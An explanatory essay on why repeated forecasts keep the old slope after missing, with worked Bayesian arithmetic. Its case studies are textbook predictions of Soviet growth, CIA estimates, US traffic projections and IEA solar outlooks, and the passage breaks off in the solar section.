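# Why forecasters keep extending a trend line that has failed

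## What does it mean to keep extending a failed trend line?

In 1961 Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* projected that Soviet output would pass that of the United States as early as 1984 or perhaps as late as 1997. By 1980 the textbook had moved those dates to 2002 and 2012, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*. In this pattern, a forecaster reissues a prediction at intervals, and events fall on the same side of it several times in a row. The next edition then keeps the old slope, or the model that produced it, and changes only the starting point or the date.

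A trend line here is a path for the future that a forecaster obtains by continuing a past rate of change or by assuming a return to it. A forecaster who sees growth fall and predicts that it will soon recover to its former rate is therefore still extending the old line. A forecast vintage is one dated edition of a repeated forecast, such as the 2013 edition of an annual outlook. The outturn is the value that people later observe.

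*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) charts actual growth against the growth forecasts that the Congressional Budget Office, the US legislature's budget agency, has published since 1976. Actual growth is one continuous line, and each year's forecast is a short line branching off it. Growth was well above the forecasts for several years in the 1990s and well below them after the 2008 recession. It takes a series of forecasts like this, rather than a single wrong one, to show that a forecaster has not learned.

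Learning, or updating, here means changing a belief or forecast by an amount that fits the strength of new evidence. A forecaster can therefore revise a forecast and still change it too little. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a study of 44 chemical plants by the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The typical first estimate was less than half the final cost, and managers still underestimated the cost of finishing at every later stage. But a forecaster may be right to change nothing after a miss, for reasons explained below with some arithmetic.

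A model yields a definite prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are claims outside the model's core, such as that the weather will be normal or that the data are accurate. When the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the assumptions, core or auxiliary, was false. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, quoted in *Hypothesis That Saves the Day. Ad Hoc Reasoning in Pseudoscience*, wrote that we propose "a maze of theories, and Nature may shout INCONSISTENT". The forecaster must then decide which assumption to give up. Model protection is the choice to keep the central assumptions and blame the failure on something else.

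That choice is sometimes correct, since droughts do happen. It becomes suspect when the explanation is ad hoc, meaning that the forecaster adds it after the failure, it saves the model, and it yields no new testable prediction. This definition follows Karl Popper, who tied the idea to a lack of additional testable content, according to Votsis in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*. The usage is not settled. *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) reviews several attempts at a definition and concludes that scientists apply the label according to taste, and that later data can make an ad hoc hypothesis respectable. This objection somewhat weakens the term as a general verdict on theories, but it matters less for forecasts, because one can check whether the explanation changed the next forecast. In *The Russians are coming! The Russians are coming!*, the statistician Gelman (2010) responded to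 Samuelson's appeals to bad Soviet weather by suggesting that if bad weather had happened before, perhaps the forecast should allow for more of it. A forecaster who believed the weather explanation would have lowered the forecast or widened its range.

### Forecasts and scenarios

Some published trend lines are not forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection in *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* as any description of the future and the pathway to it. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A scenario is a coherent and plausible picture of one possible future that is not labeled most likely. Planners use scenarios to challenge assumptions and explore what might happen, according to the glossary in PopData's *Anticipating the Future* (2025).

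For scoring purposes, a scenario is treated only as a claim about what follows if stated conditions hold. For example, a scenario might be that traffic will fall by a tenth if fuel prices double. Traffic growth while prices stay flat doesn't count against that claim, but if prices double and traffic still grows, the reasoning behind it has failed. A scenario can therefore be proved wrong, but this is harder than with an unconditional forecast because its conditions have to occur first.

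A publication's label is not a reliable guide to whether it is a forecast or a scenario. The IPCC (2007) noted that some studies use the word "scenario" for best-guess forecasts. The practical test is whether the publisher singled out one path as the likeliest at the time. A publisher who did so, and who says after the miss that the line was only ever a scenario, is offering another after-the-fact explanation.

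### How much should one miss count?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives an exact answer when two models compete. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. In the odds form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

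where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the model is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it 80 per cent probable that an economy will keep its old growth rate and 20 per cent probable that it has slowed for good. Growth then comes in well below the forecast. Growth that low happens in one year out of five on the old trend and in three years out of five after a slowdown. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third, so the odds on the old trend fall from 4 to about 1.33, a probability of 57 per cent. The forecaster should still think the old trend more likely than a slowdown, but with much less confidence. A second such miss lowers the probability to 31 per cent and a third to 13 per cent.

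A forecaster who instead starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the old trend, and reasons flawlessly from the same misses, will still slightly favour it after four misses and stop favouring it only after the fifth. Two honest people who start with different odds can therefore disagree about the same record for years.

Next, suppose that the low outturn came from a drought, and that a drought was just as probable on the old trend as after a slowdown and would have cut output as badly in either case. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were, at 4 to 1. However large the miss, it carries no information about which model is right, because evidence has to discriminate between hypotheses in order to count for or against one of them. Dropping the model at this point would be an error too. (Whether a forecaster is entitled to the story about the drought is a separate matter, and a harder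 one.)

This arithmetic depends on two conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the ratios can be multiplied together when the results are independent of one another given each model. Three misses caused by a single long recession are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The second condition is a specific rival model. A forecaster with only one model has no denominator for the ratio, because it is almost never possible to calculate the probability of an outturn given only that "some other model is true."

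Levy and Peart (2006) argue in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status* that Western economists studying Soviet planning had only one model of a planned economy, so a failed forecast looked like a failure of economics. Anyone attached to the discipline therefore had a reason to look for excuses.

### Four readings of a repeated miss

Flyvbjerg and colleagues sort the causes of forecasting error into honest mistakes, deception and bad luck, and note that managers typically blame bad luck. When a forecaster repeatedly misses in the same direction, "honest mistake" is too broad a category, because it covers both a careful person with little evidence to learn from and an equation that nobody has fixed. There are therefore four explanations to distinguish: bad luck, slow but reasonable learning, a model that repeats its error mechanically, and people or institutions protecting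 the model.

Bad luck is the easiest explanation to test. Unlucky errors should scatter on both sides of zero. If each side is equally likely and the misses are independent, six in a row will fall on the same side about once in 32 tries, and longer runs are rarer still. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) applied this reasoning to transport projects over 70 years. Actual costs exceeded the estimates by an average of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads. Nine projects in ten cost more than estimated, which is too lopsided to be luck. Among the 111 projects with a known year of decision, the estimates showed no detectable improvement over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters lacked experience or good methods. The study concludes that they had learned that low estimates get projects approved.

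That last step doesn't always hold, because forecasters can reason flawlessly and still err in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and colleagues built simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule exactly, gave them the US data available at each date, and had them predict interest rates and economic growth. Their forecasts showed the same persistent errors as those of real professionals. The errors persist because, when short-run fluctuations dominate a series, forecasters learn little from each new quarter about where it is heading over decades, and several quite different long-run paths fit the recent past about equally well. In a further simulation, where the researchers knew the true process, the forecasters' estimates were still far from it after 70 years.

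The forecasters' starting beliefs were also reasonable. In 1951 they thought it unlikely that interest rates would drift away permanently, and the United States had by then spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard with fairly stable rates. Starting with no leaning either way would not have made their forecasts much more accurate.

This shows that reasonable people could have produced such a record, not that the actual forecasters reasoned this way. Farmer and colleagues also acknowledge that learning is fast where fluctuations die out soon or the same pattern keeps recurring. Slow learning is therefore a poor excuse for the builders of railways and tunnels, who had seven decades of finished projects whose final costs were known. It is a much better excuse for someone estimating a country's long-run growth rate, who may see one or two real changes in a career. The signs of slow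 but reasonable learning are an initial belief that fitted the history known at the time and forecast vintages that move towards the outturns, however slowly.

Mechanical repetition requires no belief. Suppose average growth drops from 3 per cent to 2 and stays there (statisticians call this lasting change a location shift), but the forecasting model has a built-in return to 3. If the model closes the gap within a year, every one-year-ahead forecast will be about one point too high on average until somebody changes the equation. Rerunning the model on the data available at the time, with no human adjustment, tests for this. If the rerun reproduces the published misses, the equations are enough to explain the misses, though not why the equations stayed in use. Once staff know about the bias and have an easy remedy, the case has begun to turn into model protection.

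Evidence of protection is mostly found outside the numbers. One sign is lopsided treatment of errors. Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* quotes Levy and Peart, who report "an asymmetric response to past forecast errors" in the textbooks. Other signs would be an excuse that is repeated from one edition of a forecast to the next without changing the forecast, a private estimate that differs from the published one, or errors that reliably favour whoever paid for the work. For instance, American cities compete for limited federal transit money, and a low cost estimate helps a city win it.

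A motive to fabricate an estimate does not prove that a forecaster did so. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* concedes that people who fabricate estimates are unlikely to tell researchers, and forecasters can also be sincere when they protect a forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents randomly altered listing prices for a house. The altered prices shifted the agents' valuations, but the agents kept denying that the listing price had affected them even after hearing the result. Different explanations may also fit the same record at different dates. For example, the early forecasts may have failed through bad luck, and the forecasters may then have made excuses for ten years.

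### Famous failures are a selected sample

Forecasts that failed spectacularly and repeatedly get collected because people remember them. Chance alone would produce some of these. If a thousand forecasters each issued eight successive forecasts, and each forecast was as random as a coin toss in being too high or too low, about eight forecasters would miss on the same side all eight times. Someone who wrote up those eight and ignored the other 992 would have striking case studies of a pattern produced entirely by chance.

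In their study of the Soviet case, Levy and Peart at first called three editions of Samuelson's book "anecdotes", offered as motivation until they had examined the rest of the field. They proposed to check every introductory economics text in the Library of Congress catalogue, and published their prediction in advance. They chose the catalogue over the shelves because, they wrote, the best textbooks get stolen more often. The wider search mattered because not every textbook made the error. Marginal Revolution reports that the textbooks of Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were to Samuelson's left, described the Soviet economy more tentatively and avoided the error.

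Most collections also leave out a second group, the forecasters who held to a trend line through several bad years and were right when the series returned to it, because nobody writes articles about them. Without them, a set of famous failures can show how a forecaster comes to repeat an error, sometimes in great detail, but not how often forecasters do so or how often holding on is a mistake.

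## What went wrong in the forecasts of Soviet growth?

Samuelson's 1961 graph began in 1960, with American output at twice the Soviet level, and ran to 2000. It showed each country's output as a band, bounded by its fastest and slowest plausible growth. Levy and Peart read two crossing points off the printed curves. Soviet output would pass American output in 1984 if the Soviet economy grew at its fastest and the American economy at its slowest, and in 1997 if both grew at their fastest.

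Both dates assume the fastest Soviet growth, and only the assumed American growth differs. If the Soviet economy grew at its slowest assumed rate and the American economy at its fastest, the Soviets would move ahead after 1997. A retelling that leaves out these assumptions can make 1997 look like the latest possible date. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, for example, has the Soviets moving ahead "perhaps by as late as 1997".

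In the 1967 edition, Samuelson noted that since 1960 the United States had grown at the very top of its projected range, and the Soviet Union perhaps at the bottom of its own because of bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week. Yet the new graph showed the Soviet economy overtaking the American one earlier than before, in either 1977 or 1995. The Marginal Revolution claim that Samuelson always pushed the date further into the future is therefore wrong.

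In 1970 Samuelson restarted the graph from that year and again blamed the weather and the shorter working week for sluggish Soviet growth. Soviet output was still half of American output, and the graph now showed it overtaking American output in 1988 or 2005. By the 1980 edition those dates had moved to 2002 and 2012. Marginal Revolution reports that Samuelson never acknowledged the earlier failures. In 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, the book still included the line "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive". The economist Bryan Caplan, who studied from that edition, quotes it on the blog Bet On It. This judgment of the system gave no date, so events could not contradict it as plainly as they contradicted the graph.

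McConnell's *Economics*, another best-selling textbook, made a mistake similar to Samuelson's. It put Soviet output at half of American output in 1963 and Soviet growth at two to three times the American rate. It kept reporting faster Soviet growth through at least ten editions, according to Marginal Revolution, yet the 1990 edition still put Soviet output at half of American output.

### How long should overtaking take?

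Suppose that Soviet output is a fraction r of American output, that the Soviet economy grows at a rate s each year, and that the American economy grows at a rate a. After t years the ratio of the two is r × e^((s − a)t). Overtaking happens when this ratio reaches 1, and solving for the time gives

T = ln(1/r) ÷ (s − a)

When r is one half, ln(1/r) is 0.693. Dividing this by a growth gap of 2 percentage points, or 0.02, gives about 35 years until overtaking. For a given r, the date depends only on the gap, so two economies growing at 7 and 5 per cent cross on the same date as two growing at 3 and 1 per cent.

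The same formula can also be used to calculate the growth gap that a forecaster must have assumed to arrive at a published date. The table does this for four of Samuelson's editions, with Soviet output starting at half of American output in each graph. Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* confirms that ratio for the 1961 and 1970 editions. The ratio for the 1967 and 1980 editions is an assumption, as is the starting year in the last row.

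| Edition | Graph starts | Earlier crossing | Gap implied | Later crossing | Gap implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1960 | 1984 | 2.9 points | 1997 | 1.9 points |
| 1967 | 1960 | 1977 | 4.1 points | 1995 | 2.0 points |
| 1970 | 1970 | 1988 | 3.9 points | 2005 | 2.0 points |
| 1980 | 1980 | 2002 | 3.2 points | 2012 | 2.2 points |

The growth gap implied by the later crossing date hardly changed in two decades. Samuelson changed the starting point but kept the slope, so the predicted dates moved into the future almost as fast as time passed. In the 1967 row, the larger gap rose from 2.9 to 4.1 points, even though Samuelson described the previous seven years as good for the Americans and perhaps bad for the Soviets. Levy and Peart were reading dates off a small printed graph, so each figure could be off by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to explain the rise.

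The clearest sign of trouble in the forecasts is their starting ratio of Soviet to American output. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that the textbooks kept this ratio constant from 1960 to 1980 while reporting faster growth in the Soviet Union. These cannot both be true of the same twenty years, because a constant ratio means equal growth rates. If Soviet growth had been 2 percentage points a year faster, a ratio of 0.5 would have risen to 0.61 after ten years and to about 0.75 after twenty.

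The range in the 1961 graph excluded a ratio still at one half in 1970. Even the graph's slowest Soviet growth rate was higher than its fastest American one, as Cafe Hayek points out, so every path led to the Soviet economy eventually overtaking the American one. Levy and Peart praised the graph in their first paper for showing uncertainty, and complained in their second that the textbooks played uncertainty down. Both remarks are fair, since Samuelson's graph gave a range of dates for the overtaking but assumed that it would happen.

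An author could have made the numbers consistent by revising the figure for 1960. If Soviet output that year was 41 per cent of American output, growing 2 percentage points a year faster would have brought it to 50 per cent by 1970. To reach 50 per cent only in 1980, it would have had to start at 34 per cent. Statisticians do revise old figures, and such a revision would have been respectable if the textbooks had announced it. Students would also have learned that the earlier edition had exaggerated the size of the Soviet economy by a fifth or more. Levy and Peart, quoted on Bet On It, compare the textbooks with a Polish joke that under communism only the future is certain, because the past keeps changing.

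McConnell's figures were off by a wider margin. Suppose Soviet output was half of American output in 1963 and grew twice as fast, at 6 per cent a year against 3 per cent. It would have overtaken American output in 1986 and been about 12 per cent larger by 1990. At three times the American growth rate, it would have overtaken American output around 1975.

### Ideology or method?

Levy and Peart compared five textbook authors to test whether ideology or method caused the error. Samuelson, Tarshis and Heilbroner were liberals in the American sense, while McConnell and Bach were neutral. Samuelson and McConnell used what Levy and Peart call a thin model, a simple theory that leaves out institutions, and the other three gave a fuller description of how the Soviet economy worked. If ideology had caused the error, the three liberals should have overstated Soviet growth the most. Levy and Peart found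 that Samuelson and McConnell overstated it the most, as expected if thin models caused the error, while the textbooks by Tarshis and Heilbroner avoided it.

The thin model was the production possibilities frontier, a curve that shows the most an economy can make of one good for each amount of another. A country on the curve wastes nothing, so it can make more guns only by making less butter. In the 1948 edition, Samuelson reasoned that the Russians had no unemployment before the war and were therefore already on their curve. After the war, the same diagram showed the choice between consumption and investment. The Soviets invested a larger share of their output, and a country that does so will grow faster than an equally efficient rival.

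The weak assumption is that the country is on the curve. Full employment doesn't guarantee this, since people can be employed making things that nobody wants. Levy and Peart describe a later model, from the early 1990s, in which Soviet officials deliberately set prices too low because shortages let them take goods before everyone else. Other people had to queue, and time spent queuing produces neither consumer goods nor machines. Such an economy is well inside its curve, and a high rate of investment is no reason to expect it to grow faster than a market economy.

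Five authors are very few for testing two explanations. If two of the five made the error at random, they would be the two thin-model authors one time in ten. Sorting the authors also takes judgement, and Caplan, a colleague of Levy's, admits to being unsure what the second axis of the comparison measures. Caplan adds that an economist can draw production possibilities frontiers and still get the Soviet Union right, so the tool made the error easy but not inevitable.

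Caplan's own explanation is that Samuelson and other mainstream Keynesians were socialists at heart who went out of their way to be fair to the Soviet Union. He wants Levy and Peart to add economists from the far right to their sample. This is reasonable, since a sample of liberals and neutrals cannot show how conservatives would have judged the Soviet economy. Caplan would bet that ideology predicts assessments much better than method does once those economists are included, though he concedes that he doesn't know the data well enough to specify the bet.

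Outside economics departments, it is less clear which political side overestimated the Soviet economy. Econlib (2010) quotes the writer Matt Yglesias, who argued that the people most inclined to overestimate it were Cold War hawks, mostly on the right, who warned that America was about to fall to second place in the world. Several readers replied that the hawks of the 1970s and 1980s had thought the Soviet economy was smaller, and the army's share of it larger, than official American estimates. Caplan suspects that optimism about Soviet output served the left in arguments over economic policy and the right in arguments over defence. If so, both sides had a motive to exaggerate, and that motive cannot explain why Samuelson's book was wrong and Heilbroner's was not.

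### The expert who wants to please

Levy and Peart's first paper contains a further argument, about why an honest author would leave a failing model alone. It starts from an expert who prepares an estimate for a client. The expert cares only about accuracy, but also has some sympathy for the client, who would like the estimate to lean a certain way. In simplified form, the expert picks the estimate that maximizes

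U = E^(1 − σ) × (B^α × E^β)^σ

where E is the accuracy of the estimate, B is its bias in the direction the client likes, α and β are the weights the client gives to each, and σ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the expert's sympathy. If σ is zero, the expert reports the most accurate estimate available. With any sympathy at all, the expert gains something from bias and gives up some accuracy to get it.

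Levy and Peart apply this to Soviet factories, where accountants and managers shared the rewards of meeting the plan, and then to textbooks. A textbook author's client is the economics profession, because teachers choose the book. Levy and Peart think economists had only one model of central planning. Economists attached to that model would want its forecasts to survive, and a textbook author could go along with them without favoring the Soviet Union.

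This is ingenious, but nobody has measured σ for a textbook author, and the formula can fit almost any record. The claim that economists had a single model is easier to check. It is true of formal models, since the rivals that Levy and Peart cite appeared only in the 1990s, but not of economists' thinking more broadly. In a 1962 article, Gregory Grossman, an economist at Berkeley, argued that the lack of markets was coming into conflict with the needs of a complex modern economy. Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) treats that article as an early example of the view that specialists had come to share by the end of the decade. The single model had its monopoly in introductory theory, and a textbook author who looked up the specialist literature would have found an alternative.

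### Was it a fair use of the growth theory of the time?

The economist Brad DeLong has defended the forecasters. In the version quoted in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*, DeLong reconstructs their reasoning from the Solow model, the standard theory of growth since the 1950s. In that model output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is technological and organizational competence, and α is a fraction that fixes how much capital contributes. DeLong's forecasters accept that central planning is inefficient, so Soviet A is lower than American A. They see no strong tendency for the proportional difference to widen. But a totalitarian state can hold consumption down and put the savings into factories, so Soviet K will in time become much larger, and enough capital can outweigh the lower competence.

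The model does allow this, but only if the less efficient country invests a much larger share of its output. In the long run, capital per unit of output settles at a level proportional to the share of output that a country invests. If α is one third, as is commonly assumed, output per worker is then proportional to A^1.5 multiplied by the square root of the investment share. If Soviet A was 80 per cent of American A and the two countries were otherwise alike, the Soviets would have had to invest about twice the American share of output, permanently, to match American output per worker. They would have had to invest nearly three times the American share if Soviet A was 70 per cent of American A, and eight times if it was 50 per cent. Matching total output would require less investment if the Soviet workforce was larger. DeLong's argument therefore requires that the Soviet Union was only mildly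 inefficient.

The model also implies that extra investment speeds up growth only for a while, and that the advantage fades as capital approaches its long-run level. It does not justify a growth gap that stays at 2 points for 35 years, or one that restarts at 2 points in every new edition.

Some of the gap came from catching up, since a poor country can copy techniques that a rich one had to invent. Caplan (2010) accepts that this could have given the Soviets faster growth for a time, but replies that forecasters who relied on this alone would not have predicted that the Soviets would pass the United States. Capitalist countries were also catching up, and faster. In Trachtenberg's figures for 1950 to 1973, output grew by 5.1 per cent a year in the Soviet Union, 5.9 per cent in West Germany and 9.3 per cent in Japan. Skousen (1997) notes in *The Perseverance of Paul Samuelson's Economics*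 that the middle editions of Samuelson's book nonetheless had chapters on the Soviet Union and China instead of Japan and West Germany.

The evidence also came to contradict DeLong's premise about competence, which a forecaster could hold in good faith in 1961 but hardly in 1980. In 1973 Harvard's Abram Bergson, the leading academic in the field, published estimates of Soviet productivity growth, meaning the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not account for. It was 1.7 per cent a year from 1950 to 1958 and 0.7 per cent from 1958 to 1967. Even the most sluggish Western economies did much better, according to Trachtenberg, so the productivity gap was widening.

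Samuelson may not have used the Solow model at all. A reader commenting on Caplan's reply at Econlib (2010) suggests that Samuelson simply extended current growth rates to show students how much they matter over time. The reader also passes on a report that Samuelson said in the 1976 edition that the Soviets would never catch up if their growth fell below the American rate. The report is third-hand, and the claim is true of any two growing economies. If accurate, the report makes the graph look more like a scenario. But in 1967 Samuelson had checked the graph against events and explained the difference, as an author would with a forecast.

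### The specialists made the same forecast, then changed it

In the late 1950s the specialists expected as much Soviet growth as Samuelson did. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned in a 1958 speech that Soviet economic expansion was the most serious challenge the United States had faced in peacetime. In 1959 he told Congress that Soviet industry was forecast to grow 8 or 9 per cent a year, and that the gap between the two economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970 unless American industry grew faster. The following June the *New York Times* reported a CIA forecast that Soviet output would grow 80 per cent in ten years, or about 6 per cent a year.

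By the CIA's estimates, Soviet growth fell from about 6.5 per cent a year in the late 1950s to about 4.5 per cent in the early 1960s. American growth doubled, from 2.8 per cent in President Eisenhower's second term to 5.7 per cent in the four years after Kennedy took office. The Soviet lead in growth had been nearly 4 points, which makes Samuelson's 1961 graph look fairly cautious for its time, but that lead disappeared within a few years.

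The CIA announced in January 1964 that Soviet growth had slowed to below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. Rush Greenslade, the agency's leading expert on the Soviet economy, admitted he was surprised by how suddenly the slowdown had come, "like a horse going lame". The analysts' first explanations resembled Samuelson's. They blamed bad harvests and military spending, which had risen by about a third in four years.

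Bad weather did not explain the whole slowdown in Soviet growth, because growth recovered only part of the way to its old rate when harvests improved. By 1970 CIA analysts had also given up the explanation that military spending was to blame. Military spending should have slowed growth by taking resources from investment, but the CIA found that investment had risen from about 23 per cent of output in the late 1950s to about 27 per cent by 1969. Defence had taken about 13 per cent of output in the mid-1950s, when growth was fast, and about 9 per cent in the 1960s, when it was slow.

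Bergson also changed his mind. In 1961 he had doubted that growth would soon slow much, because Soviet planners could set the rate of investment as high as they liked. He later saw a limit to this. If a country invests a constant share of its output, investment grows only as fast as output, and in the long run so does the stock of capital. The Soviet workforce was growing more slowly than output. Without rising productivity, output could keep growing at the same rate only if capital grew faster than output, which required investing a larger share of output every year and leaving a smaller share for consumers. By 1966 Bergson called the slowdown a "very familiar fact", and Greenslade called it a well-known story.

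Later CIA estimates show an uneven decline in Soviet growth. It partly recovered to 5.2 per cent a year in the late 1960s, then fell in each half of the 1970s and again in the early 1980s. In a 1977 paper, the agency expected growth of 2 to 3.5 per cent a year in the 1980s.

### Errors about growth and errors about size

After the Cold War, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of continuing to report a soaring Soviet economy and of believing that economy was three times as large as it turned out to be. These are separate charges, because an analyst who overstates Soviet output by the same proportion every year gets the size wrong but the growth rate right.

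On growth, Trachtenberg shows that Moynihan was wrong about the period after the early 1960s. The CIA's gloomy reports were also mostly public. According to the agency, its analysts published 86 unclassified papers on the Soviet economy in congressional volumes between 1962 and 1987, in addition to annual reports. MacEachin, a former deputy director of the agency, had an interest in a favourable verdict, but he cites the judgement of a 1991 review committee, which found most of the agency's reports on Soviet output from 1979 to 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely".

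Kontorovich (2001), in *Economists, Soviet Growth Slowdown and the Collapse*, argues that economists persistently predicted too much Soviet growth and failed to foresee its virtual end between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Trachtenberg rejects the charge that they overlooked the decline, and his quotations support him. But the quotations don't establish how accurate the forecasts were, which would require comparing a series of predictions with actual growth. Both accounts can be right if the specialists kept lowering their forecasts but growth fell even faster.

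The CIA probably overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, though by much less than Moynihan claimed. It put Soviet output at 58 per cent of American output in 1975. Angus Maddison, an authority on historical national accounts, later estimated that the ratio peaked at about 45 per cent around the same year. By his estimate, the CIA's ratio was nearly a third too high. If the CIA had overstated the Soviet economy by a factor of three, as Moynihan claimed, the American economy would have been at least five times as large as the Soviet one, and Trachtenberg doubts that a country so poor could have built the Soviet armed forces.

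Predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one failed chiefly because of errors about growth, rather than about the starting ratio of Soviet to American output. If Soviet output grows 2 percentage points a year faster, a starting ratio of 58 per cent puts overtaking 27 years away, and Maddison's 45 per cent puts it 40 years away. Even a ratio of one sixth only delays it to 90 years. But if both economies grow at the same rate, the Soviet economy never overtakes, whatever the starting ratio.

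### Who changed their forecasts?

In 1970 the CIA estimated that Soviet output had risen from 48 per cent of American output in 1961 to 51 per cent in 1969, so Samuelson's "half" was close to the best figure available. But that rise implies that the Soviet economy grew less than 0.8 percentage points a year faster than the American one, and at that pace the Soviets would have caught up around 2058. Samuelson's 1970 graph showed them catching up in 1988 or 2005. He had some excuse for the 2005 date, because the CIA's later figures put the growth gap at about 2 points in the late 1960s, and someone who looked only at those years could have drawn that path.

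Samuelson had no such excuse in 1980. The CIA had publicly forecast Soviet growth of 3.5 per cent at most. At that rate, the Soviet economy could overtake the American one by even the later of his new dates only if American growth was 1.3 per cent or less for three decades. He had written a note about the first misses in 1967, so inattention cannot explain his whole record. McConnell left no comparable explanation, and careless copying from one edition to the next would explain his figures just as well as attachment to a theory would.

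Tarshis and Heilbroner made more tentative claims, so they had less to correct. The specialists made much the same forecast as Samuelson and had more at stake. They lowered it within a few years and checked their excuses against data on harvests, investment and defence. If Kontorovich is right, they still didn't lower it enough.

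## Why did traffic and solar forecasts keep the same slope?

Samuelson restarted his graph from new figures and kept the old growth gap. Two official bodies have done much the same. The US Department of Transportation kept forecasting too much traffic, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, kept projecting too little solar power. Both corrected the level, the latest observed value from which the line starts, but for years they did little to change the slope, the rate of change from there on.

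### Sixty-one misses on the high side

Every few years the U.S. Department of Transportation sends Congress a report on the condition of American roads. It includes a 20-year projection of vehicle-miles travelled, the total distance all vehicles cover in a year, which many people read as a measure of how much new road the country needs. Sundquist compared the six reports since 1999 with the traffic later recorded in *New travel demand projections are due from U.S. DOT* (2013). All 61 yearly projections that could be checked were too high. The 1999 projection for 2012 was more than 22 per cent above the actual figure. The newest report, published in 2012, projected 3.3 trillion miles for that same year, which was almost 11 per cent too high.

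These projections overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 61 independent tests. The count also appears to include each line's starting year, when any miss must come from differences in traffic measurement. The forecasts still did badly. If the 1999 report's line started at the right level in 1997, it must have grown about 1.3 percentage points a year too fast to be 22 per cent too high by 2012. If it started 3 per cent too high, the excess was still 1.1 points a year. Sundquist found that the slope of the projections stayed nearly constant from one report to the next, even though actual traffic growth began to flatten in the 1990s and traffic began to fall in the 2000s.

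The department mostly added up numbers from the states, which send it traffic figures for their roads and estimates of future traffic. States were forecasting, in Sundquist's words, "as if they expect the year to be 1980 forever". The official manual lets them take the estimates from elaborate travel models or from "projections of existing travel trends", so a state may simply apply a growth rate to each new count, and that rate can be decades old.

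Adding up road-level forecasts can overstate total traffic, because planners who look at one road at a time can miss changes in the population or the economy that limit traffic as a whole. For example, if planners in two neighbouring towns each expect the same new residents, the total counts those residents' driving twice.

McCahill's *U.S. DOT: States overestimating VMT growth* quotes the department's 2015 report to Congress, which explains the delay by describing many states as waiting to learn whether the new data were "one-time phenomena or the start of new long-term trends". Waiting was reasonable for a while, because driving per person dropped suddenly from 2005 and the recession of 2008 and 2009 was a possible temporary cause of part of the drop. But a state that is unsure whether a change will last has no reason to publish the old growth rate in full. If it thinks that growth of 1.8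 per cent and no growth are equally likely, its best single forecast is 0.9 per cent. By 2013 the US Energy Department, which was predicting the same traffic, had cut its forecast for light vehicles to 0.9 per cent a year, half the rate in its 2006 edition.

The transport department took longer to lower its forecast. In February 2014 it told Congress to expect traffic growth of 1.36 to 1.85 per cent a year through 2030, although traffic had not grown by even 1 per cent in any year since 2004, according to Streetsblog USA's *The Feds Quietly Acknowledge the Driving Boom Is Over* (2015). A new federal forecast then cut the lower rate by 24 per cent and the higher one by 44 per cent, to about 1.04 per cent in both cases. For its 2015 report to Congress, the department lowered the states' estimate of 1.41 per cent a year to the same 1.04 per cent, the lowest growth rate it had forecast in fifty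 years.

After the federal government corrected its national forecast, Tony Dutzik, an analyst who had helped with Sundquist's comparison, told McCahill that state forecasts were still significantly higher. States use their own forecasts to choose which roads to build, and a high forecast helps justify the spending.

Traffic rose 2.3 per cent in 2015, when the economy was strong and petrol was cheap, which must have encouraged anyone still expecting the old trend to return. But traffic never got back to the old trend line. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, if the pace of the first ten months held, which is the amount the department had forecast for 2012.

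The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the department's road agency, now publishes a national forecast based on economic and population trends. FHWA (2025) projects growth of 0.7 per cent a year to 2043, with a range of 0.5 to 1.0 per cent depending on how the economy does. Over 30 years the rate is 0.6 per cent, the same as in FHWA (2023). The rate is low partly because the US population is expected to grow by only 0.2 per cent a year, down from 1.0 per cent in recent decades. Traffic grew by about 1 per cent in the first ten months of 2025, at the top of the agency's range, but a single year is little evidence about a 20-year rate. The agency warns that its range covers only uncertainty about the economy, not about such things as remote working and driverless cars.

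### Solar projections that went flat every year

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published every autumn, projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra has for several years plotted these projections against actual additions. On his chart, actual additions rise steeply, while the projections branch off as flat lines. Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest data, but never seemed to adjust the trend after the first year.

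Koomey, an energy analyst, looked at the 2017 and 2018 editions and described a path on which solar additions stay around 100 GW a year for two decades. In 2025 the world added 605 GW by the agency's own count, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

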